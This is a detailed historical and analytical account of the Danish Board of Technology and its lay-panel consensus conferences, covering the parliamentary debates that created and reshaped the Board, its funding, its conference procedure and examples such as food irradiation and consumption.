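# The Danish Board of Technology and publicly funded participatory technology assessment

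## What is participatory technology assessment?

The Danish Board of Technology was a public body that studied new technologies for the Danish parliament, the Folketing, and the public. The state funded it from 1986 to 2012. Its best-known method was the consensus conference, a public meeting lasting several days. At the conference, a panel of people with no professional knowledge of a technology question experts about it and then write a report on what should happen. Sclove (2010), in *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, counted at least 16 other countries where organisers had tried some version of the consensus conference.

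Citizens on such a panel take part in one form of technology assessment, which is the organised study of a technology's likely effects on society, and of the policy choices it raises, in order to inform a decision. Testing whether a device works is a separate job, and it was not part of the Board's work, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a directory from the network of European parliamentary offices in this field. The German research institute Europäische Akademie (2004) explained the difference using the example of a bridge. An engineer works out how to build the bridge, while an assessor asks whether anyone needs one there, whether a ferry would do, and what each option would mean for health, the economy and the environment. The assessor may also compare a suspension bridge with a drawbridge, but only if the decision depends on it.

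Technology assessment began as the work of experts. It becomes participatory when citizens, or the groups a technology affects, join them in judging the technology.

### Congress and its experts

In the 1960s members of the US Congress had to vote on large technical programmes designed by the executive branch, which also employed most of the people who could evaluate them. "We have to take a great deal on faith," Representative George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, said in a 1963 hearing quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Senator Edward Bartlett complained more sharply that year that committees took their expert advice from the same scientists who had thought up a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it. Legislators therefore lacked independence as much as knowledge, and more testimony from the same people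 would not have helped.

Congress created its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. Its basic function was to give "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. The chairs of congressional committees and the office's governing board could request studies, and the director could start one after consulting the board. The board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party. Staff analysts wrote the reports with substantial help from outside contractors and advice from panels of experts and representatives of organised interests. A report typically took two years and went to the committees of Congress. According to Sclove, most members and their aides read only the executive summary. The reports set out options but did not recommend any of them. The office produced about 750 studies and papers of various kinds before Congress cut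 off its funding in 1995.

This model relies on experts for the facts and options, and on elected politicians for the values. That division of labour sounds sensible, and it protected the office from accusations of making policy.

### What participation is supposed to add

Values enter a study long before a politician reads it. Somebody has to decide which effects to investigate, which options to compare and what counts as a good result, and the Europäische Akademie points out that these decisions are at least partly value judgements. If a study of a new pesticide measures crop yields and river pollution but leaves out what happens to small farms, the researchers have, intentionally or not, taken a position on small farms.

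In *Why do we still need participatory technology assessment?*, Hennen (2012) explains the need for participation using three models of scientific advice from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In the "decisionistic" model, politicians choose the goals and scientists tell them the means. In the "technocratic" model, every political question is ultimately factual, so expertise can replace debate. Both models assume that facts can be separated from values in political decisions, which Habermas thought was impossible. He proposed a "pragmatist" model instead, in which people use scientific knowledge to judge whether a goal is feasible and what it costs, and use their values to judge whether that knowledge is relevant. This exchange depends on an informed public debate. Hennen concludes that technology assessment is impossible without some kind of participation.

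Even if Habermas is right that experts and politicians cannot do the job by themselves, it does not follow that a panel of fifteen citizens should fill the gap, since parties, newspapers and pressure groups also carry public debate. Advocates of citizen panels give three further reasons. The usual way of dividing them goes back to work by Daniel Fiorino in 1990, which the US National Academies have also drawn on.

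One reason to involve citizens is that they have a right to a say (the "normative" rationale). Technologies can change people's lives as much as laws do, often without anyone voting on them. Sclove gives the example of American cities in the late nineteenth century, where sewage in the drinking water caused typhoid epidemics. State governments set up regional authorities to manage the water. Public health improved dramatically, but towns lost control over their own affairs, and there had been no political debate about that loss. The argument from rights would hold even if citizens made the report worse. However, only a few people can sit on a panel, and it is far from clear how their participation gives everyone else a say.

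Another rationale, called "substantive", is that citizens improve the assessment. They know things about daily life that specialists overlook, and they may be more willing to discuss right and wrong. Sclove's best evidence is a pair of reports on mapping the human genome, one from the OTA in 1988 and one from a Danish lay panel in 1989. The OTA devoted 11 of its report's 218 pages to social and ethical matters, and included nothing of substance from them in the summary. It described the core issue as how to divide money between genome research and other biomedical work. The Danish panel began with its social and ethical concerns. It recalled the eugenics programmes of the 1930s, asked for more research on how environment and inheritance interact, and worried that parents might one day abort a fetus for being colour-blind or left-handed. Fourteen of its 15 members wanted a law against most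 screening for such conditions.

The contrast is striking, but it rests on one pair of documents, and Sclove is hardly a neutral reader because he initiated the first American consensus conference on the Danish model. He says that the comparison involves subjective judgement, and that the OTA's report had much more technical detail and depth. The OTA also made no recommendations, so its report was bound to sound blander than one from a panel whose members had come to make some. Two reports are not enough to show how much of the difference comes from the people and how much from their instructions.

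The remaining reason is that involvement makes decisions easier to accept (the "instrumental" rationale). People may accept a decision more readily if they, or people like them, helped make it, and the government avoids an expensive fight. Sclove cites a 1991 European Commission study in which Danes were more likely than other Europeans to understand and support their national biotechnology policy. By then Denmark had held several consensus conferences and hundreds of local debates on the subject. These may have been the cause, but Danes may simply trust their government more than other Europeans do, and a comparison between countries cannot rule that out. This rationale also makes critics suspicious. Hennen reports that they accuse European institutions of using participation to win back public confidence while pursuing the same innovation policy as before. He thinks the critics expect too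 much of participation, but he grants that practice has fallen well short of the official announcements.

These reasons are worth keeping apart because a panel may succeed on one and fail on another. *Inserting the Public into Science* (2005) lists them as separate criteria: whether a decision gained democratic legitimacy, whether more information went into it, and whether people found it more acceptable in practice. A panel that reconciles the public to a choice the minister has already made does well on acceptance and badly on the other two. If a panel instead raises a serious objection nobody had thought of, it may improve the decision but also cause a national controversy.

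### An example: irradiated food

In May 1989 the Board held a consensus conference on food irradiation, the treatment of food with ionising radiation to kill germs and slow spoilage. By then, scientists had answered much of what they could about it. In a written reply to parliament (Hansard, 1989), a British health minister summarised the advice of national and international expert bodies that there was no evidence of a toxic hazard, or of special nutritional or microbiological problems, at average doses of up to 10 kilograys (a measure of the radiation the food absorbs). Delegates at an international conference agreed that irradiation could reduce both foodborne disease and losses after harvest, according to conclusions published by the United Nations' nuclear agency (IAEA, 1989).

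These are questions for an expert panel because answering them requires measurements, and if a toxicologist gets a measurement wrong, colleagues are likely to notice.

Other questions depend partly on what people value. Do people in a rich country with good refrigeration want this treatment at all? How sure should a government be before it allows a new process for everybody's food? Is a label enough for shoppers who dislike the idea, or should they be able to assume that their food is untreated? Experts can inform the answers by estimating what a label would cost or how much uncertainty remains. But a toxicologist has no more authority than any other citizen to decide how much uncertainty is worth accepting for strawberries that keep longer.

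After the conference, the Folketing decided against irradiation for everything except dry spices. Such a decision need not contradict the toxicologists, since one can believe that a food is safe and still see no good reason to allow it. European law has left national governments the same kind of choice. The EU-wide list of foods that producers may irradiate has contained only dried herbs, spices and vegetable seasonings, according to EFSA, the EU's food safety authority. Once another food had a favourable scientific opinion, each government could decide whether to allow its irradiation.

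The two sorts of question are not always easy to separate. Whether irradiation would tempt producers to be careless about hygiene is a factual question, but the evidence may be limited, and people's guesses tend to follow their values. A lay panel has no special ability to guess correctly either. The Europäische Akademie records a related worry among critics of participation, who doubt that an assessment can include a citizens' discussion without weakening its scientific part.

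### From doctors to citizens

The consensus conference began in American medicine as a way of settling technical questions. In 1976 members of Congress were alarmed at the cost of health care, especially expensive techniques, such as coronary bypass surgery, that hospitals had adopted before anyone had studied them properly. In *Consensus Development*, Perry (1988) recalls the response of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. The study that proposed the new NIH programme, which Perry led, distinguished a "technical consensus", on whether a treatment was safe and effective, from an "interface consensus", which would also cover cost, law and ethics. The NIH would seek the technical kind and leave the wider questions to another mechanism. Its first consensus development conference, in September 1977, was on detecting breast cancer.

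The format resembled a trial. Over three days a panel heard experts testify, questioned them in public, withdrew to write a statement and read it out. Researchers, clinicians and statisticians sat on the panels, with some places for ethicists, lawyers, patients and other representatives of the public. Organisers searched the literature to make sure that no panellist had already published a position on the topic. They were just as careful about the topics. According to Baratz, in *Background Paper for the Committee to Improve the NIH Consensus Development Program*, a topic had to be open to clarification on technical grounds, and the outcome was not to depend mainly on the panellists' value judgements. (The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* gives a different account, in which the NIH used the conferences to foster social acceptance of medical practices where science had no clear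 answer. The NIH's own rules for choosing topics fit badly with that.)

Denmark imported the method in 1983, again starting with breast cancer. Jorgensen's *Profile of the Consensus Development Program in Denmark* describes a programme under the Danish Medical Research Council and the Danish Hospital Institute that already differed somewhat from the American one. Politicians and journalists sat on the questioning panel beside doctors, academics and patients' representatives, and informing the public was a main goal. That first panel declined to recommend general mammography screening because it found no evidence that screening worked. The experts who had testified held the opposite opinion and were unhappy with the result. The programme had no panel of ordinary citizens, but it already separated the people who gave evidence from those who reached the verdict, the feature that later made the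 format useful to the Board.

According to *Consensus Conferences in Different Countries* (Buch Andreasen, 1988), medical experts dominated consensus conferences in some countries and used them to improve clinical practice, while organisers in other countries addressed the public and political decision-makers. Buch Andreasen, who worked at the Danish research council, thought the Danish experience showed that the format could influence decisions well outside medicine.

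The Board took that step in 1987, with a conference on gene technology in industry and agriculture. Lay people now had the panel seats, and they prepared over two weekends before they met the experts in public. The Board also chose different topics. The NIH had screened out questions that depended on value judgements, but the Board sought them out. Sclove describes its typical topic as one that called for judgement on ethics and government policy as well as on disputed science. Professionals had a much weaker claim to the seats when the questions were of that kind. Lars Klüver, later the Board's director, argued that lay people learn a great deal during a conference and may change their opinions, but keep their basic values, and can speak for the public because they have no political or professional agenda. The Open University, which reports his argument, reasonably adds that opinions and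 values are hard to separate on a subject such as abortion.

### Dates

The table lists the dates EPTA gives for changes to the Board's legal form, and adds the first lay conference and the most recent name change.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1986 | The Folketing sets up the first Board of Technology, Teknologinævnet, for a limited period. |
| 1987 | The Board holds its first consensus conference with a lay panel, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. |
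| 1995 | Under a new act, Teknologirådet, an independent public institution, replaces Teknologinævnet. |
| 2012 | The public Board comes to an end, and on 20 June a private non-profit foundation takes over its work. |
| 2024 | The foundation renames itself Democracy X. |

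## How did Denmark set up, govern and pay for its Board of Technology?

The Board began as an opposition project. In the mid-1980s a Conservative-led coalition governed without a majority, so the other parties could pass laws the government disliked when they agreed among themselves. They needed several attempts to agree on a technology assessment law.

Lone Dybkjær of the Social Liberals, a small centre party, was the most persistent advocate. In January 1981 she and three colleagues proposed an independent "technology academy" with 17 members elected by the Folketing (*Forslag til Lov om et teknologiakademi*, in the official parliamentary record, Folketingstidende, 1981). That bill failed, and so did her April 1984 bill for a technology board (Folketingstidende, 1984). In January 1985 the Social Democrats, the largest party, proposed a resolution calling on the government to set up a 15-member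 council under a ministry, with the minister appointing the members and choosing the chair (*Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om teknologivurdering*, Folketingstidende, 1985).

Almost everyone in the debate that followed favoured technology assessment (Folketingstidende, 1985). Industry minister Ib Stetter said he did too, but he opposed the council. He thought the people who ran a development programme should also have to assess it, and feared that they would leave the job to a separate body if one existed. His concern had some merit, since a ministry that can send awkward questions elsewhere has less reason to ask them itself. But his alternative left the people running each programme to judge their own work, which members of the US Congress had complained about in the 1960s.

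Helge Sander of Venstre, the main liberal party, thought the public already had plenty of information. He pointed out that one regional telephone company had held meetings about a new cable network in all 117 municipalities it served. When a Left Socialist member asked whether the company had told people there what the network would cost them, Sander replied that prices were not the topic.

Dybkjær objected to involving the ministry. Her party would support only a body independent of it, and the Social Democrats said they would not insist on the ministry's involvement. She reintroduced her bill in February. The Social Democrats' spokesman recalled in May in Folketingstidende (1985) that his party then invited the parties in favour to negotiate. The majority backed the Social Liberal bill instead of the resolution. The bill became law on 6 June 1985, with the government parties voting against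 it.

### A trial period

The law set up a board of 15 people for three years from 1 January 1986. Folketingstidende's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om et teknologinævn* (1988) reproduces the rules on membership. The research councils chose three members and the adult-education associations chose two. The trade unions, employers, local authorities, consumers and the industry ministry's technology council together chose six. That council was called Teknologirådet, the name the Board itself took in 1995. A committee of nine members of the Folketing chose the remaining four, by majority vote if necessary, and recommended one of them as chair. Members of the Folketing could not sit on the Board. The Folketing was to review the law in its 1988–89 session.

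Appointing the members took so long that by early 1988 the Board's supporters wanted another year before anyone judged it. Folketingstidende (1988) records the government's dissatisfaction with the Board in the debate of 1 March. Bertel Haarder, the Venstre minister for education and research, had visited the OTA in Washington and had expected the Board to link the Folketing with Denmark's best experts in a similar way. He complained that parliament had instead created another adult-education association, when Denmark already had plenty. He also objected to the Board's grant of 1.2 million kroner to NOAH, an environmental group that in his view had no expertise in gene technology. The Conservative spokesman wanted the state to stop paying for the Board altogether, arguing that Denmark needed to promote technology, not fear it.

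Jytte Hilden, a Social Democrat, replied that Haarder was blaming the Board for doing the job parliament had given it. She added that they had both sat in the meetings that assigned it a large public information campaign on biotechnology. Her reply was fair but did not resolve his complaint. Haarder wanted expert advice for legislators, while the Board's founders had also wanted public debate, and a small organisation would struggle to do both to everyone's satisfaction.

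A general election took place before the bill for an extra year could pass. Afterwards the Social Liberals joined the Conservatives and Venstre in government, and the three parties agreed to improve the Board rather than abolish it. In October 1988 Haarder therefore introduced almost the same bill he had opposed in March.

### The 1988 bill to abolish the Board

The Progress Party, which grew out of a tax protest, was not bound by the coalition's agreement. In November it introduced a bill to close the Board from 1 January 1989. The sponsors argued in Folketingstidende's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om et teknologinævn* (1988) that the Board's reports had no connection with the Folketing's legislative work. They wanted to leave the initiative on new technology to private firms and to put the 11.4 million kroner the Board would spend in 1989 towards tax cuts.

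The actual saving was probably less than half of that. In March Haarder had told the Folketing that the 1988 budget contained 3.3 million kroner for running costs and 7.8 million for grants, but that 6.5 million of the grants did not depend on the Board's existence. Subtracting those grants from the total leaves 4.6 million, the same amount the government expected another year of the Board to cost.

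When the bill was debated on 2 December (Folketingstidende, 1988), Haarder had to defend the Board. He said everyone knew he had never been an enthusiast, but that one can either abolish or improve an institution one does not find ideal, and the coalition had agreed to improve this one. As a minister, he said, he naturally had to keep to the agreement. He did see ways to get something better, "perhaps even something good", out of the Board.

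Mogens Elvensø, for the Progress Party, accused the Board of misinforming the public. He cited an editorial in the engineers' weekly *Ingeniøren*, which said the Board's press releases on the biological effects of the fields around power cables, irons, toasters and cookers had only caused fear and confusion. The editorial also predicted "nonsense for millions" from the Board's next project, which had 23 million kroner for public education and assessment on biotechnology. Elvensø thought people should look for correct information mainly in trade journals and in what private firms published, though firms are not an independent source on their own products.

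Marianne Jelved of the Social Liberals replied that an editorial expresses a newspaper's opinion, and that nobody should accuse a public institution of something so serious on the basis of one. She had read most of the Board's publications and found that they drew widely on companies and universities. She said part of the 23 million kroner would go to adult-education associations across the political spectrum, so that people could discuss gene technology in local study circles with speakers they chose. Elvensø insisted that the Board had twisted a few words from the reports it relied on. Neither quoted the press releases, so it is unclear from the debate whether the charge was true.

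The bill was also awkward for the Progress Party because its first sponsor, Kim Behnke, chaired the nine-member committee that oversaw the Board. Jelved remembered him working hard that summer to get the Board more money for 1989. The Socialist People's Party asked whether he would now resign as chairman. Behnke was not in the chamber, and Elvensø did not answer.

No other party that spoke supported abolition. The Social Democrats, the Socialist People's Party and the Social Liberals liked the Board. The Conservatives said that an evaluation was under way and ought to finish. Venstre was still not especially keen, but it would vote for the extra year. That same day the education committee recommended the extension with only the Progress Party dissenting, according to Folketingstidende's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ændring af lov om et teknologinævn* (1988). The Board was less popular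 than this result suggests, because two of the parties that backed the extension had voted against creating the Board and were now keeping a bargain with the third party in their coalition.

### Why parliament let go in 1995

The review was due in 1988–89, but the Folketing had postponed it year after year, as research minister Frank Jensen explained when he presented a new bill in January 1995 (Folketingstidende, 1995). Jensen was a Social Democrat, and the parties that had founded the Board while in opposition now led the government. He called the Board a success story and wanted to end the argument over its future by making it permanent. He also hoped it would win the broad parliamentary support it had lacked in 1985.

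The main loss was the nine-member committee. Elsebeth Gerner Nielsen, a Social Liberal, compared it to an appendix because it had no connection with the standing committees that dealt with legislation. Behnke, who had chaired it for years, said people were too often unsure whether the committee or the Board was supposed to act. Venstre also objected on constitutional grounds that the minister lacked the power to match his responsibility. He appointed the Board's members and answered for its money, but had to accept a parliamentary committee's nominees for some of the seats.

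Jensen made the Board a self-governing institution outside the central administration. Neither he nor any parliamentary committee could give it instructions.

Kjeld Rahbæk Møller of the Socialist People's Party thought this would ruin what he called probably the best technology board in the world. He argued that the public had trusted the Board because it belonged to the Folketing and was therefore independent of the ministries. Under the bill, the minister would pick the chair and three other members, and the Folketing would no longer pick any. Behnke, from the other end of the political spectrum, shared some of this concern and thought the Board should be able to examine the research minister's own affairs. The Red-Green Alliance feared that a minister could influence the Board through extra grants for particular projects. It also wanted to ban private gifts.

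Their worry was reasonable, though four seats out of eleven do not give a minister control. The old committee also seems to have offered little protection, since its chairman had put his name to a bill abolishing the Board. But it had given a few members of every parliament a formal reason to pay attention to the Board, which now depended on members taking an interest without one.

The bill changed little in committee. The research committee's report, Folketingstidende's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om Teknologirådet* (1995), notes that the Socialist People's Party still preferred the old arrangement but would vote for the bill to preserve the broad agreement. The Progress Party credited the Board with helping to make Danes more at home with new technology, but recommended rejecting the bill. It did not think taxpayers should pay for technology assessment, and wanted the Board to inform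 people about technology without judging it. On 31 May the Folketing adopted the Act by 109 votes to 7 (Folketingstidende, 1995), with only the Progress Party voting against. Venstre and the Conservatives, which had voted against a temporary Board ten years earlier, voted for the permanent one.

### What the Act contained

The Board's purposes under the Act were to follow technological development, to study the possibilities and consequences of technology for society and the individual, to initiate independent technology assessment, and to pass on the results to the Folketing, other political decision-makers and the public to encourage popular debate. The Act's articles, with later amendments, are in an annex to the research ministry's draft bill to repeal it, Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2011).

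Under the Act, the Board could choose its own methods but had to favour those that involved individual representatives of the population directly in the assessment. The Act did not mention consensus conferences.

| | 1985 law | 1995 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 15 | 11, plus a council of up to 50 representatives |
| Chosen by a committee of the Folketing | Four, including the chair | None |
| Chosen freely by the minister | None | Four, including the chair |
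| Members of parliament | Excluded | Excluded |
| Duration | Three years, then a review | No end date |
| Funding | Set each year in the budget | Set each year in the budget |

The unions nominated two of the other seven members of the new board, and the employers, the adult-education associations, the business development council, the local authorities and the research councils nominated one each. Members served for three years and could serve one further term. The board decided what the organisation would work on. The Folketing and the government could propose topics, but the board did not have to accept them.

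The council of representatives was meant to involve a wider range of groups. The Act reserved seats for named organisations, including five for unions, five for employers, and others for the consumer council, the cancer society, conservationists and disabled people's organisations. The ministry could add up to nine people. The council met twice a year to discuss current issues and suggest projects, but had no decision-making power. The parties still argued over its seats. During the committee stage, the farmers' main organisation and the banks won places, but the Conservatives failed to get one for the national church. Behnke recalled that consultants had found attendance too low even on the old 15-member Board. His party predicted that many of the new representatives would come to meetings without reading their papers because they would assume someone else had prepared.

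In return for this freedom, the Board had to report once a year to the Folketing and the public. The minister supervised its administration, the national audit office checked its accounts, and both could demand any information they considered necessary.

Under the Act, parliament and the government had no obligations to the Board. They did not have to answer a lay panel's report, debate it, or explain why they had ignored it. Ministers did not have to consult the Board before introducing a bill on technology, and the Board had no right to demand information from ministries or companies. During the first reading, Jensen had promised that the Folketing's research committee would see the proposed board before he appointed it, and had said that the law would require the Board to work with the relevant parliamentary committees. Neither point is in the articles as they stood in 2011.

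Rahbæk Møller might not have minded that nobody had to reply to the Board. He told the Folketing that the old Board had never advised anyone, because its job was to create debate, and he objected to the new name partly because *råd* means both "council" and "advice" in Danish. In his view, a panel succeeds if people argue about its report, even if no minister replies. But the Act made the Board an adviser to the Folketing and the government, and an adviser cannot know whether anyone has considered its advice if nobody has to respond.

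The Act also did not guarantee funding. The Board was permanent in the sense that its law had no expiry date, but its funding depended on each year's budget. If a majority left the grant out, the Act would remain in force but the Board would have no money for its work. One article provided for the Board's closure, in which case the treasury would take over its rights and obligations.

### The core grant

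The Board relied on a core grant, a yearly appropriation that it could spend on topics it chose. In 1995 Jensen told the research committee that 10 million kroner was already set aside for 1996. The explanatory notes to the bill earmarked about a third of the budget for public education.

The Act coincided with a change in how the state funded the Board. Until then, a ceiling on the Board's wage bill had limited how many staff it could employ, so it hired consultants instead, who charged VAT. From 1996 it could divide its grant between wages and other costs as it liked, but it could no longer reclaim VAT. Jensen expected most of the VAT expense to disappear once the Board could hire people directly. He promised to look into raising the grant to cover the rest, and said he did not intend the Board to do less work.

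In 2011, the last full year before the repeal, the grant was 10.5 million kroner, or about 1.4 million euros. Danish consumer prices had risen by roughly 40 per cent since the mid-1990s, when the Act was new, so the grant was worth about 7.5 million kroner in the prices of that time. It had risen slightly in nominal terms but lost around a quarter of its real value. The number of staff it could pay for had probably fallen by more than that, since Danish wages rose faster than prices.

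The grant had been higher before a large cut in 2001, which the 2011 bill does not mention. The date leaves some doubt about which government was responsible. The Folketing normally passes a budget in the preceding December, so a cut in the 2001 budget would have been made by the Social Democrats and Social Liberals, who were then in office. If the cut came after the election of November 2001, the new government of Venstre and the Conservatives under Anders Fogh Rasmussen made it. The second seems likelier to me, though only on circumstantial evidence. That government began closing councils and boards across the state within weeks of taking office, and Fogh Rasmussen argued in his New Year address that Danes did not need experts and arbiters of taste to make decisions for them. If the Board lost its money for that reason, it was an odd target, since much of its work was getting ordinary people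 to question experts.

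## How does a consensus conference work?

The idea of letting ordinary people question the experts came up over beers one Friday around 1987. "After the weekend, everyone still agreed it was a good idea," recalls Lars Klüver, who became project manager for the first conference. Previously, the Board had relied on experts and opinion-formers, according to Visscher (2012). The Board later published its standard procedure on its website, and the Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference* reproduces the version from September 2002.

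### Before the panel meets

The Board chose the topic without input from the panel. Each year it asked members of the Folketing, organisations, companies and citizens for ideas, and for the 2002 programme it received 172. The Board's eleven governors picked 20. The staff wrote two pages on each, covering who was already working on the problem and whether any of the Board's methods would help. The governors then chose six or seven projects and approved a detailed plan for each, with a method, a timetable and a budget. Heierbacher's case study, *The Danish Board of Technology*, describes this process and draws on an interview with one of the Board's project managers.

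A topic suited a consensus conference if it mattered to society at the time, needed expert knowledge, had clear limits and raised "unclear attitudinal issues", the Board's term for issues on which people had not yet made up their minds.

Each project had a small team, usually a manager and an assistant, and often someone to handle publicity. The team had help from a planning group of outsiders who knew the subject or had a stake in it. These details come from *DBT（デンマーク技術委員会）が用いる多様な参加型手法*, a Japanese guide to the methods on the Board's website in October 2007, by Wakamatsu (若松, 2009), who had spent a year in the Board's office. Planning groups varied a good deal. The one for the 2005 conference on brain research had eight members, all doctors or researchers, according to the Board's account of that year's projects (Teknologirådet, 2006).

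The team then invited, for example, 1,000 randomly chosen people over 18. From those who wanted to take part, it selected 14 with as wide a mix as possible of age, sex, education, occupation and home region. Wakamatsu adds that it also wanted people who were open-minded and interested in the topic. Fourteen people are too few to be a statistical sample of a country, and *The Consensus Conference* (Klüver, 2025) describes the aim as diversity rather than representativeness. It gives the usual panel size as 12 to 16.

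### From the first weekend to the final document

The panel prepared over two weekends, with reading material on the topic. Its members got to know each other, wrote the questions for the conference and helped choose the experts who would answer them. A professional facilitator, described on the Board's website as the panel's advocate, guided the work.

The panel got much of its power from writing the questions before the experts spoke. The experts knew in advance what the panel wanted to hear about, whereas experts who choose their own subject tend to talk about what interests them.

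On the first day, 12 to 15 experts gave talks that addressed the questions from financial, biological, legal, social or ethical angles. On the second morning the panel asked individual experts to explain or expand on their talks, and the audience could ask questions too. The experts and the audience then had the rest of the day off while the panel wrote. Late in the evening the whole panel discussed a first draft, and smaller groups then refined the answers. The panel tried to find wording that all its members could accept.

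On the last day the panel presented its final document to the experts, the audience and the press. The experts could clear up misunderstandings and correct factual errors, but they had no influence over the panel's opinions. The Board put the document and the experts' papers into a report for the members of the Folketing.

The Board says the conference lasts three days, while Heierbacher says four. The dates support four, since the 1993 conference on infertility ran from Friday 29 October to Monday 1 November, according to Participedia's *Danish Consensus Conference on Infertility* (2020), and the later ones on gene therapy, genetically modified food and brain research also ran from a Friday to a Monday. Probably three of the days were open to the public, and the panel used the other for writing.

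The citizens controlled the questions and the final document, but the governors picked the topic, the staff picked the panel, and the Board supplied the panel's first reading material. Klüver's claim that the citizens control every phase, including the framing of the topic and the choice of witnesses, is therefore too broad. Even on the choice of experts, the Board said only that the citizens took part when it described the process in 2002.

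### Time, staff and money

A conference could easily take more than a year to arrange. According to Blok's *Experts on public trial* (2007), the governors put a project on the economic value of the environment into the 2002 programme, and the panel held its conference in May 2003. The brain research panel was quicker, first meeting in the spring of 2005 and holding its conference that November, even with a European meeting in between. The report itself did not take long. The gene therapy conference ended on 25 September 1995, and the project manager dated the introduction to its report, the Danish Board of Technology's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* (1995), October 1995.

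The cost is harder to determine. The Board's website gave prices for its methods, but Wakamatsu notes that they left out staff wages. According to Heierbacher, the Board received about 13 million kroner a year in the early 2000s and spent a third of it on technology assessment. Divided among six or seven projects, that comes to roughly 620,000 to 720,000 kroner each, or somewhat under 100,000 dollars. A consensus conference probably cost more than the average project, since the Board had to bring 14 citizens together three times and hire a hall.

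The brain research project gives a rough upper limit on the cost. It covered nine countries, and the King Baudouin Foundation in Belgium and the European Union together contributed at least 1.8 million euros, or about 200,000 euros (1.5 million kroner) per country. But that money also paid for two meetings in Brussels with 126 citizens who spoke many different languages. Each national partner also contributed a year of one person's work. This was a serious commitment for an organisation with about a dozen staff, and it helps explain why the Board rarely held more than two conferences a year.

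### Fourteen consumers at Christiansborg

In 1996 the Board and the Danish Consumer Council held a conference at Christiansborg, the parliament building, on how to make consumption less harmful to the environment. The Board's *The Consumption and Environment of the Future*, by a member of its project staff, lists everyone involved. The planning group had six members: two from the Board, two from the Consumer Council, one from Copenhagen's food inspectorate and one from Risø, a national research laboratory.

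The panel had seven women and seven men, aged 25 to 72, with an average age of 43. Eight of them lived in Jutland and only three in or around Copenhagen. They included a farmer, a major, a secretary and a former attaché. The panel was less varied in occupation than in age and region. Three members were teachers and three were students, and nobody was listed as a factory worker, shop assistant or unemployed.

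The panel asked, among other things, how economic growth could become sustainable and how individual consumers move from knowing about a problem to acting on it. Twelve experts answered. They included two economists, a sociologist, a psychologist, an agronomist, and people from a manufacturer, a retail chain and an advertising agency. There was also a biologist from NOAH, the environmental group whose grant had annoyed Bertel Haarder in 1988. Someone from advertising can help explain why people buy things, but a committee of environmental scientists might not have thought to invite one.

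The panel concluded that consumers had little reason to buy greener goods, which cost more and were harder to find. It wanted support for greener production, and taxes on resources and pollution to make prices include environmental damage. It also wanted Denmark to adopt the Swan, a Nordic label for the products that do the least harm to the environment. Changing prices this way would take a long time, but the panel thought an effective label could start right away. It had little patience with further studies of whether to act: "We have sufficient knowledge to act even now!"

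The tax proposal is standard environmental economics, so here the panel was endorsing an idea that economists already had. The endorsement is still useful to a politician who wonders whether voters would accept such a tax after hearing the arguments. But a panel of 14 is weak evidence of that, particularly because its members had volunteered to spend weekends on environmental issues.

The document also shows a difficulty with the rule that experts may correct only facts. The panel considered its most important point to be that society cannot increase material growth without speeding up environmental destruction. This is a claim about how economies work, and an economist who expected cleaner technology to break the link could have called it an error. It is also plainly a statement of what the panel cared about. The Board's rule does not settle who decides whether experts may correct such a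 statement.

### Brain research and the half-hour meeting

A panel could have more work to do after it finished writing, as happened with the 2005 conference on brain research. The Danish panel was one of nine national panels, each with 14 members, that worked in parallel on how society should use its growing knowledge of the brain. In June all 126 citizens met in Brussels and settled on six themes that became the framework for the national conferences, so the Danish panel had less freedom over its questions than earlier panels. The citizens met again in January 2006 and gave their recommendations to the European Parliament. Vandensande, Rogers and Steyaert report in *Meeting of the Minds* that there were 37.

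The Danish members also wanted to speak to their own politicians, so on 16 January they wrote to ask for a joint meeting with the Folketing's health and science committees. The health committee's secretary told members in a note, *Anmodning fra Teknologirådets borgerpanel om hjerneforskning om fælles møde med Sundhedsudvalget* (Christensen, 2006), that the Board had asked for half an hour, preferably just before the committee's ordinary meeting on 15 March. Representatives of the panel presented their recommendations that day, and the politicians received them well, according to Teknologirådet. The panel had first met about a year earlier.

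### How many conferences were there?

Participedia's *Danish Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Foods* (2020) gives the usual figure of "more than 20" Danish consensus conferences between 1987 and 2011. The Board's own list, which it called complete in September 2002, has 22. Adding the conferences on the value of the environment and on brain research brings the total to 24. Participedia's *Danish Consensus Conference* (2020) dates the environment conference to 2002, probably because the project began that year.

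There may have been more consensus conferences after 2005, but a later overview, Teknologirådet (2008), lists the Board's projects from 2003 to 2008 by title and does not give their methods. The total is therefore at least 24.

| Subject | Conferences |
|---|---|
| Genes and biotechnology | Gene technology in industry and agriculture (1987), mapping the human genome (1989), genetically engineered animals (1992), gene therapy (1995), genetically modified food (1999), genetic testing (2002) |
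| Environment and natural resources | Dangerous production (1988), air pollution (1990), greener agriculture (1994), consumption and the environment (1996), fishing (1996), noise (2000), the economic value of the environment (2003) |
| Food safety and chemicals | Food irradiation (1989), chemicals in food and the environment (1995) |
| Medicine | Infertility (1993), brain research (2005) |
| Transport | Private cars (1993), information technology in transport (1994), road pricing (2001) |
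| Computers, work and education | Educational technology (1991), electronic identity cards (1994), teleworking (1997), electronic surveillance (2000) |

On biotechnology, the panels tended to accept some uses and reject others, distinctions that a yes-or-no opinion poll would mostly have missed. The 1992 panel called it "entirely unacceptable" to engineer new pets but thought it ethical to use the same methods to develop a cancer treatment, according to an essay from the Context Institute. The 1999 panel on food wanted strict rules and full information for consumers rather than a complete ban. It also wanted more public research, so that the authorities would know as much as the manufacturers they were supposed to control.

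### The other methods

The Board held 17 conferences in the eleven years to 1997 but only seven in the next eight years. By then it had many other methods. The table, based largely on Wakamatsu, shows the main ones.

| Method | Participants | Length | Output | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | 12–16 citizens, 12–15 experts | Two weekends and about four days | Agreed report | National issues that raise questions of values and regulation |
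| Citizens' jury | 16 citizens, with experts and interest groups | Five days | Answers to set questions, with votes | Finding out where informed citizens disagree |
| Scenario workshop | 25–30 local politicians, officials, specialists, business people and residents | Two days | Shared vision and action plan | Local problems the participants can act on |
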